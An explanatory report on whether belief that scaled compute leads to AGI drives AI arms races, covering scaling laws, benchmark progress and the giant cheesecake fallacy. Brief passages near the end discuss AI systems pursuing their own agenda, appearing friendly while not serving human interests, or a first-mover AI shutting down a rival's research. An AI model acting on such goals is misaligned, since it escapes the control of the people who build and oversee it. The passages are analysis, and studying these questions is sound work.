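# Does the pursuit of AGI through scaled compute drive AI arms races?

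## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An arms race is a build-up in which each side increases its capability because its rival does. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, executives and analysts have used the phrase for competition in artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China. A common explanation of this competition is based on two expectations shared by many people who build AI and many who govern it. They expect that training systems on ever more computing power will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and that whoever builds it first will gain a lead nobody else can close. If both expectations are right, coming second would be a disaster, so each competitor speeds up, which gives the others a reason to go faster still.

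The March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* describes the fear that the first country to build AGI might gain an "insurmountable strategic advantage". It concludes that this "creates a classic arms race dynamic", but then argues that the thinking behind it is deeply flawed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used similar terms in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that recommendation alongside President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

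Not all talk of a race depends on AGI, though. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In the plan's opening, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), the White House predicts that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". That could happen even if nobody ever built AGI.

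### Compute, AGI and what lies beyond it

Compute means both the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system and the chips that supply it. In deep learning, the dominant method in AI, a system learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Compute matters to this method because, according to Rendall and colleagues, developers have been able to improve performance steadily for at least a decade by using more data and computing power. Researchers have also measured scaling laws, regularities that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The scaling hypothesis, which goes well beyond those measurements, is that training broadly similar systems with more compute and data is enough to reach AGI.

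The scientist and author Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the hypothesis, wrote in Fortune (2025) that about half a trillion dollars had been invested in AI based on it. He quoted Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who said in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" De Freitas's remark is good evidence of what one prominent researcher believed. The spending is harder to interpret, because a company that only wanted to sell chatbots would also have bought chips.

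Narrow AI is good at a specific kind of task and cannot transfer its skill to others. Common examples are chess programs and the software that recommends products in online shops. AGI, by contrast, would be capable across many kinds of task, but people disagree about how capable it must be. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several such definitions and criticizes most of them, some for wrongly treating human cognition as general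 and another for demanding more than finite resources could deliver.

The disagreement matters in practice because competitors racing to build AGI need some shared idea of when one of them has built it. A few writers already maintain that AGI has arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable by dividing human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and testing two OpenAI models on them. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but the uneven results are still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could therefore be very useful to an army or a software company and still fall short of AGI on this test. Such systems aren't narrow AI either, so there is a wide gap between the two terms, and today's leading models have been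 in that gap for years.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Those who expect it soon after AGI often have in mind a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. This loop matters in arguments about racing because it could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in terms of complete world domination.

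Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The case for racing implicitly depends on it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct that case, the advantage goes to whoever controls AGI while competitors do not, so a developer who builds AGI first but cannot direct it does not gain that advantage.

### Three things called a race

Firms compete for customers, and a company that comes second can still make a great deal of money. People often call this competition an arms race when the sums get large, even if no army is involved. For example, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling as having "helped to set off a computing arms race", meaning that developers wanted more computing power to train larger models.

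An AGI race is a contest between firms or states to build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are "primarily driven" by the goal of getting there faster than others, so moving fast is not enough without that motive. They add that a race needs a goal state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race, and they doubt that anything short of a decisive strategic advantage could serve as one. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, whose 2020 article *The race for an artificial general intelligence* models a contest for a single prize, mean roughly the same thing by an AGI race, but without the condition about motive. They also use the term "AGI arms race", but they explain in a footnote that they mean a competition among firms, government labs and inventors to invent the first AGI, not a conventional arms race in which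 opposing forces hurry to develop new weapons.

In an arms race proper, each side builds because the other does. The race has no finish line and can go on for decades. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports an argument by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that competition in AI fails the standard test for an arms race, because AI is a diffuse, general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and military spending on it is far below the abnormal growth rates that mark real arms races. Scharre thinks it looks more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The same work also distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernization. Two countries may both buy autonomous drones, each for its own reasons, and their spending figures will look just like those of an arms race.

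These three can occur separately. A government that believed AGI would solve its economic problems might pursue it as fast as possible even without a rival. Two armies might build up drones to match each other while dismissing AGI as science fiction. The word "race" is also used for other kinds of competition. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a 2025 post on US policy, lists five contests between the United States and China, including the race for AGI, one to bring AI into the economy, and one to shape the global market for AI technology.

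Distinguishing the senses also shows that some objections apply more to one than to another. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor fails because competition in AI has no end point and knowledge leaks quickly to competitors who are behind. If they are right, this seriously weakens the idea of an AGI race, which requires a prize the winner can keep, but it does little to weaken the idea of an arms race, since arms races have never had an end point.

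Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, also points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) that people may be racing when their situation does not reward it, much as chess champions might play furiously at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. She asks whether going fast is in anyone's interest. Whether a belief makes people go fast is a separate, causal question, and a false belief can have as much effect as a true one.

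### The claim in four links

The claim that the pursuit of AGI through compute drives an arms race is really a chain:

1. Actors believe that scaling will yield AGI.
2. They believe that the first to reach it gains a lasting advantage.
3. These beliefs change what they spend or decide.
4. Rivals respond in kind.

The chain resembles the four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. But they are reconstructing an argument that a government *should* race. The chain concerns what governments and firms actually do, so the rival's behaviour is something to explain as well as a premise.

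A belief that AGI is near does not always lead to a race. An executive may hold that belief but also be sure that competitors will copy AGI within months, which leaves less reason to be first. A minister may believe that AGI is near and that being first matters, but lack the chips or the money to act. Or one side may act on these beliefs while the other carries on with plans it already had, in which case the two are not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that an AGI race was under way, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

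The links can also feed back on each other. Arbel and Tokson describe the race metaphor as a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. One government invests because it thinks the other is racing, the other sees the investment and concludes the same about the first, and after a few rounds both are racing. On this account, a mistaken belief about a rival could start a race even if nobody had thought hard about scaling.

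The chain does not include safety. Many writers make reduced safety part of what racing means, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum introduce the race to AGI as investing heavily while "deprioritizing concerns about safety", although their formal definition covers only speed and motive. It seems better to treat reduced safety as a possible consequence of racing, because if it were part of the definition, nobody could find out whether racing causes it. A company might race and still test its systems thoroughly, or it might test too little even without a close competitor, because testing costs money.

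### What else could explain the build-up

The simplest alternative explanation is profit. Better models attract customers and have needed more compute, so firms buy compute. Another is great-power rivalry. The United States and China compete over trade, territory and influence, and on this view they would compete over any important technology, even if neither were pursuing AGI. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, and suggests that escalating economic and political rivalry is one reason the arms race metaphor persists for a technology with such wide civilian use. Narrow AI also has military uses, such as guiding drones or sorting through intelligence, which give armed forces a reason to match one another whatever they think about AGI.

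By contrast, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about AGI as a tool of global dominance are a main driver of competition and justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion American initiative to build AI infrastructure. But a story can justify a project without causing it, since backers who wanted the data centres for commercial reasons would still have found the story useful.

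What would tell these explanations apart is mainly how actors behave when the motives point in different directions.

| Explanation | What the actor mainly pays for | What should make it slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in AGI and a lasting lead | Training the most capable general models | Signs that scaling has stalled or that leads do not last |
| Profit | Products, and the chips to serve customers | Weak sales or expensive finance |
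| Great-power rivalry | Whatever the rival values, in AI and elsewhere | Better relations with the rival |
| Military uses of narrow AI | Drones, targeting, intelligence analysis | Poor results in the field, or agreed limits |

If an actor builds up at full speed without believing in AGI, the belief is not necessary for a race, and if another believes in AGI and has the means to race but does not, the belief is not sufficient. Even then, the belief could still make a build-up larger or faster, and the most useful thing to know would be by how much. Real cases are also harder to classify than those in the table, because AGI might be the most profitable product ever sold, so a firm chasing profit and a firm chasing AGI can look identical for years. The best clue is probably whether a firm would accept second place, as one seeking profit could but one that expects the winner to dominate everyone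 could not.

Different links need different evidence. Measurements of scaling help to show whether the belief in scaling is true and when people had good reason to adopt it, but not who holds it. Evidence of who holds it has to come from what people say, and they may have incentives to misrepresent their views. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use national-security rhetoric strategically, and that the arms race narrative is a central argument for limiting regulation in the United States. OpenAI, for instance, has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would hurt the country in its race with China. A speech about the race is therefore weak evidence of motive, and a costly decision, such as continuing to fund training that has no early prospect of revenue, is stronger evidence.

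Conceptual arguments, helped by past cases in which a country kept or lost a technological lead, address whether the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Formal models show what rational competitors would do if they held the relevant beliefs, but not whether real competitors hold them. Simulation games and surveys provide more direct evidence about real people, though the players in a game risk nothing. The effect on conduct can be studied through the record of companies and governments, including budgets, release dates, export rules and, most importantly, the order of events. The response of rivals is the hardest link to establish because it requires evidence that the second country would have done less if the first had done less, and governments seldom write that down where outsiders can read it. Historical arms races help somewhat, since archives sometimes open decades later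 and reveal what each side thought the other was building.

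## Whether more compute has produced general ability

Whether it is reasonable to believe that scaling will yield AGI depends largely on how much models have improved with more compute so far. Researchers have measured this in two ways. They track how well models predict text, which has improved very regularly with compute. They also test what models can do, which bears more directly on AGI but is much harder to forecast.

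### How a scaling law works

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Researchers test this on text the model has not seen by recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model is given the first three words and the researcher records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The prediction loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over all the tokens. Lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30, and one that gave each of them 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

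In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI paper that helped set off the rush for computing power. They found that loss fell along a power law as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same percentage. For compute, a common way to write it is

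L = E + k / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because language is partly unpredictable (somebody who really likes something may not mean chocolate). Everything above E is reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent α at about 0.05 for compute, though they left E out of their formula and so treated the whole loss as reducible.

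With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and a company that can forecast the result of a training run before paying for it can justify a much bigger run. Kaplan, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, still recommends loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

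A developer also has to decide how to divide compute between model size and training data. The number of operations needed for pretraining is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much data.

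Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute pays for about three times as much of each. They gave each quantity its own term in the formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the fitted formula, the data term made up more than four-fifths of Gopher's reducible loss, so making the model larger would have helped very little. The team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on most of the tests they tried.

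The largest developers now train well past Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run afterwards. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the ratio at up to a hundred times Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla still shows that a better model doesn't always require more compute, since DeepMind got a much better one from the same amount by allocating it differently.

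### Why lower loss does not say which abilities appear

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any ability that people care about. A model's loss might fall slightly because it has learned to spell rare surnames, or to notice when a step in a proof does not follow. The scaling law predicts the size of the fall but not what the model learned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

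Smooth progress in prediction can also look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get the whole calculation right only about 11% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argued that many apparent leaps came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. That makes the leaps less mysterious but not much easier to forecast, since a forecaster would still have to know how each ability depends on accuracy at each step.

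Two models can also have similar loss but very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Much of the difference came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

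### Scale alone, or scale with new methods

The premise behind an AGI race has two versions. The strict scaling hypothesis is that scale alone is enough to produce AGI. A weaker premise is that scale is enough when developers combine it with new training methods, including some not yet invented.

The two methods that have mattered most are reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time. In reinforcement learning, a pretrained model attempts problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to answers that scored well, such as a correct solution in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. In longer reasoning, the model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. The methods work together because reinforcement learning trains the model to use the extra steps well. Both use compute, but the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 described only pretraining.

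OpenAI's figures, published by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in November 2026, favour the weaker premise. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. But this doesn't show that extra scale had stopped working. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before 2026. If so, the loss hardly changed because of one company's engineering troubles, and we don't know what a larger run would have achieved.

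In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download depended on release date and on the loss of the underlying pretrained model. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models had been improving by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the improvement (35% to 75%, allowing for statistical error) came without any gain in pretraining. The other half reflects more than added compute, because better data and better model designs also lower the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether these results carry over to the leading closed models.

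Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, which uses unusual programming tasks, did not speed up. Epoch says this may be because those tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The result counts slightly against the belief that these models have general intelligence, since it suggests that the new methods help most on the kinds of tasks developers have targeted.

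### How reinforcement learning scales

If half or more of the progress comes from methods like these, it matters how much extra compute can improve their results. The philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, tried to work this out in October 2025 from charts that OpenAI had released with its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The charts plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against two kinds of compute.

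Using 100 times as much compute for reasoning at run time raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, Ord estimated that a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more pretraining compute, and earlier research had estimated that the resulting gain was equivalent to using about 1,000 times as much compute at run time. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as run-time reasoning for the same gain, one more step of that size would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

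According to Ord, reinforcement learning produced such large gains so cheaply because so little had been spent on it to begin with. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But in July 2025 a chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap gains of this kind were nearly over and that progress would depend more on letting models reason for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

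Ord's arithmetic is hard to fault, but the slopes come from one kind of test at one company, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis. They also reflect the methods of 2024 and 2025. A better method can shift or steepen the curve, and pretraining, which Ord took to have stalled, started improving again a few months after he wrote. On the Epoch index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) 158.6. In November 2026 the group reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against an earlier trend of about 14 points a year. The slowdown has not come, but only the companies could say whether Ord was right about the cost of reaching these scores.

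### The sceptics and the record

Wim Naudé, one of the two economists behind the model of a contest for a single prize, concluded in *The Race Against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (2019) that no "singularity" was imminent, partly because deep learning was an unlikely route to a superintelligence. Gary Marcus gave a more detailed technical argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He argued that neural networks need enormous amounts of data, transfer poorly to situations unlike those they trained on and struggle with open-ended reasoning. Reaching AGI would therefore require supplementing deep learning with other techniques, above all the explicit manipulation of symbols, as in algebra or ordinary computer programs. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he added that scaling laws are only observations, which might stop holding at any time, and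 that they do not measure comprehension.

Tests designed to require more than memory are the fairest way to judge this case. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That same month, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup.

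Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge with very hard questions from many disciplines. The best model scored 8% when Long Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, with the model allowed to use tools such as web search.

Results like these contradict the forecast that deep learning would stall well short of such tasks. Marcus's narrower claim, that bigger networks alone would not be enough, has held up better, since developers also added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools. He argued in 2025 that models that write and run code had vindicated his call to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. That is partly fair, but a neural network trained with very large amounts of compute still writes the code.

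Switching from one setup to the other raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by almost 30 points without further training. Even if compute had grown tenfold in the eight months between March and November, reducible loss would have fallen by only about 11% at the 2020 exponent. Loss and ability are only loosely connected, so nobody can rule out that such a small drop caused the rise in scores over those months, but better methods seem more likely to account for most of it.

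The best models also answer some easy questions inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are simple for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same kind of unevenness in GPT-5, though at a much lower level of ability. If AGI means matching the most an expert can do, the best current models are quite close in some fields, but they have further to go if it means being as dependable as a person across all ordinary tasks.

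### What lies behind the faster fall in loss

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining, in which a predictor is trained on a very large body of data. He published the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal company code that the models had not seen.

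*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

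Some of the acceleration might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of text, and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Ord has also objected that recent models train more on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results weaken that objection. He found that it made little difference whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture, although he could only test open models. Techkoll reports that the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's.

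If the acceleration is real, whether compute could explain it depends on how fast OpenAI's compute was already growing. OpenAI's chart doesn't show this because its horizontal axis gives dates rather than compute, which Raschka regrets. When compute grows by a constant factor each year and nothing else changes, a scaling law makes reducible loss fall by a constant percentage, so the yearly fall shrinks gradually. To make the yearly fall seven times larger, a company would have to raise its yearly growth factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI had been quadrupling its pretraining compute every year, it would have had to start multiplying it by about 16,000 a year, which is impossible. If it had been adding only 30% a year, multiplying it by about six each year would have been enough.

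According to gw, OpenAI was much nearer the second case. It fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. This explanation doesn't depend on AI having helped with the research, and it implies that part of the steep fall came from catching up and will not last.

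The rival explanation is that AI systems now do enough AI research to speed it up. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with research. METR's staff saw internal data, so the estimate is more than a guess. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

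One outsider, nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation for the speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. He points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Pachocki expects a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That puts AI's largest contribution in the future, which fits gw's account of 2026 better than the idea that a revolution is already under way.

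According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the Epoch index. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which can raise test scores even when pretraining is not improving, as seems to have been the case at OpenAI before 2026. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that ability accelerated just as much.

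### Compute and better methods are hard to pull apart

Better methods were a large part of progress long before AI could help find them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling, all with halving times between six and eight months. At eight months, six years of research would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 500.

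Patel and Han got a much smaller figure when they tried to reproduce such gains. They trained small models with every combination of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. Differences in scale may explain most of the gap between 44 and 500. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations that greatly improve large models do little for small ones. Patel and Han likewise think better designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, since earlier designs tended to break down as models grew.

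The contributions of compute and new methods can't be neatly separated, because new methods often help only with more compute, and developers need compute to find them by testing ideas in training runs. This is still true when AI agents do the research, since they also run on chips. A company would therefore order much the same hardware under either version of the premise.

They disagree about how much hardware alone matters. If scale alone were enough, the competitor with the most chips should win, but if methods matter as much, a rival with fewer chips and better ideas can keep up, and developers have a reason to hide their ideas. When Anthropic explained its redactions to METR, it said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

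### Whether the belief is reasonable

The strict scaling hypothesis has never been tested in isolation, because every developer changed its methods while adding compute. The available evidence counts against it as an account of the past three years. The weaker premise, that scale and new methods together will keep producing more general systems, has much better support. Scores have risen steeply on tests designed to be hard for these systems, and someone who held this premise would have forecast the period since 2020 better than someone who expected progress to stall.

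Going from there to AGI is still an extrapolation. Patel and Han raise the possibility that developers will run short of useful text, and leave open how far artificially generated data can replace it. By contrast, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Informed people can reasonably hold either view on the present evidence. A government or company can reasonably treat AGI through scaling in the next few years as a serious possibility, but not as a certainty.

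Most of the results that now support a version of the belief that scaling produces general ability came too late to explain why people first held it. When Nando de Freitas announced in May 2022 that the game was over, reasoning models did not exist and the public had not yet seen ChatGPT. The evidence for scaling consisted mainly of loss curves and a few models that wrote fluently and reasoned badly.

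## The giant cheesecake fallacy

Someone who expects scaling to produce AGI still has to explain what the AGI would do. People often skip this question, a mistake Eliezer Yudkowsky named the giant cheesecake fallacy in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted by August 2006 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

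His example is deliberately silly. Someone notices that more intelligent beings can make larger cheesecakes, works out that a superintelligence could make them as large as cities, and concludes that "the future will be full of giant cheesecakes". The reasoning goes from what a superintelligence could do to what will happen, without considering whether it would want to make cheesecakes.

The same mistake appears in arguments for and against building powerful AI. Some argue that we should not build it because it could overcome all human resistance and wipe us out. Others argue that we should because it could develop medicines that would save millions of lives. Both assume, without saying so, that the AI would choose to do these things. Yudkowsky also finds the fallacy in the claim that safe AI is impossible because an advanced system could rewrite its own code to remove any constraint. Being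 able to change its goals does not give a system a reason to change them, and its existing goals may give it a reason not to. He compares this to how he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder.

The conclusions could still be true, and Yudkowsky thought the danger from AI was very serious. He says that these arguments commit the fallacy when they are made without support for the missing step. Someone who gives a good reason to expect a particular motive has not committed the fallacy.

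### How the fallacy entered the debate about races

Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, surveyed what economists knew about AI. The race in his title is between workers and machines, and the fallacy comes up later, when he discusses superintelligence. He mainly accuses optimists of it. People may want giant cheesecakes, and a superintelligence may be able to supply them, but nobody can assume that it will. He thinks the worst offenders are some members of quasi-religious movements inspired by technology, including Way of the Future, which wanted to create an AGI to rule humanity as a god.

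Naudé adds that an AGI would more likely pursue its own agenda. This goes further than Yudkowsky's point because it is also a claim about motive, which needs its own support. Yudkowsky warned against asking what "AIs" will want, since possible minds vary far more than human minds do. The LessWrong wiki entry *Giant cheesecake fallacy* compares talk of AIs as a single tribe to an ethnic stereotype.

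The wiki's version of the cheesecake story also contains a sentence about Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards denser chips and cheaper computing power. Naudé quotes this sentence and cites the published chapter for it, but the passage he cites does not contain it. In that passage the superintelligence could have come from anywhere, so the fallacy is not specifically about compute.

Naudé himself connects the fallacy to compute in two sentences near the end of his paper. He writes that because of the fallacy, "pursuit of an AGI can lead to an AGI arms race". He does not explain how, but presumably he means that people who assume an AGI will serve them will overvalue it. He also says that if governments and big corporations believe more compute will eventually turn narrow AI into AGI, the race for AGI will spill over into the existing arms races in AI.

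That is an early statement of the claim that belief in scaling drives racing, but it is conditional, and Naudé gives no evidence about which governments or companies held the belief. He thought narrow AI was unlikely to lead to AGI, so on his account a mistaken belief could feed a real race. He also quotes the writer Sam Harris, who suggested in 2015 that a mere rumour of AGI might make people "go berserk". Harris was conjecturing about how Russia or China would react to news from Silicon Valley.

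A year later, Naudé and Nicola Dimitri cited the fallacy in their article on the race for AGI. They list three dangers: competitors might cut corners on safety, a malevolent group might win, or the winner might build an AGI that appears friendly but does not serve human interests. They connect the fallacy with the third danger, which changes its meaning slightly, from a mistake in someone's reasoning to a fault in a machine. The two are related, because a winner who had made the mistake would not look for the fault. Their model gives winning a value of 1 and losing a value of 0, so the winner's payoff is the same whatever the AGI goes on to do.

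### Where it applies to the argument for racing

The argument for racing to AGI can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. More compute will produce AGI.
2. AGI will be powerful enough to dominate any rival.
3. That power will serve whoever built the AGI.
4. Therefore it is much better to build AGI first than to let a rival do so.

The fallacy is to assume that because an AGI could dominate its builder's rivals, it will do so on its builder's behalf. For most technologies, this assumption needs no defense. A missile has no preferences about where it lands, so the country that owns it also controls most of the power it provides. But the AGI in this argument makes plans and acts on them, so its owner might not control its power in the same way.

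Yudkowsky thought there might be a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends on the first mind to cross some threshold, such as rapid self-improvement. In one of his scenarios, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before a competing AI does. It then obtains nanotechnology six hours before its competitor, which could be enough time to shut down the competitor's research. Politicians who talk about winning the AI race rarely describe anything so extreme, but in this scenario the AI is the winner, and its builders benefit only if they succeeded in giving it goals that match their own.

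The giant cheesecake fallacy does not refute the scaling premise. The person predicting cheesecakes has already assumed that technology will produce a superintelligence, and the error is in what that person infers from it. The scaling premise therefore has to be judged on the evidence from loss curves and test scores, which concerns only capability. Yudkowsky argued that better hardware lets people build AI with less understanding of how it works, and he saw no obvious reason why it would also make the AI friendly. If he is right, a developer who succeeds through sheer compute has, if anything, less reason to be confident about what the system will do.

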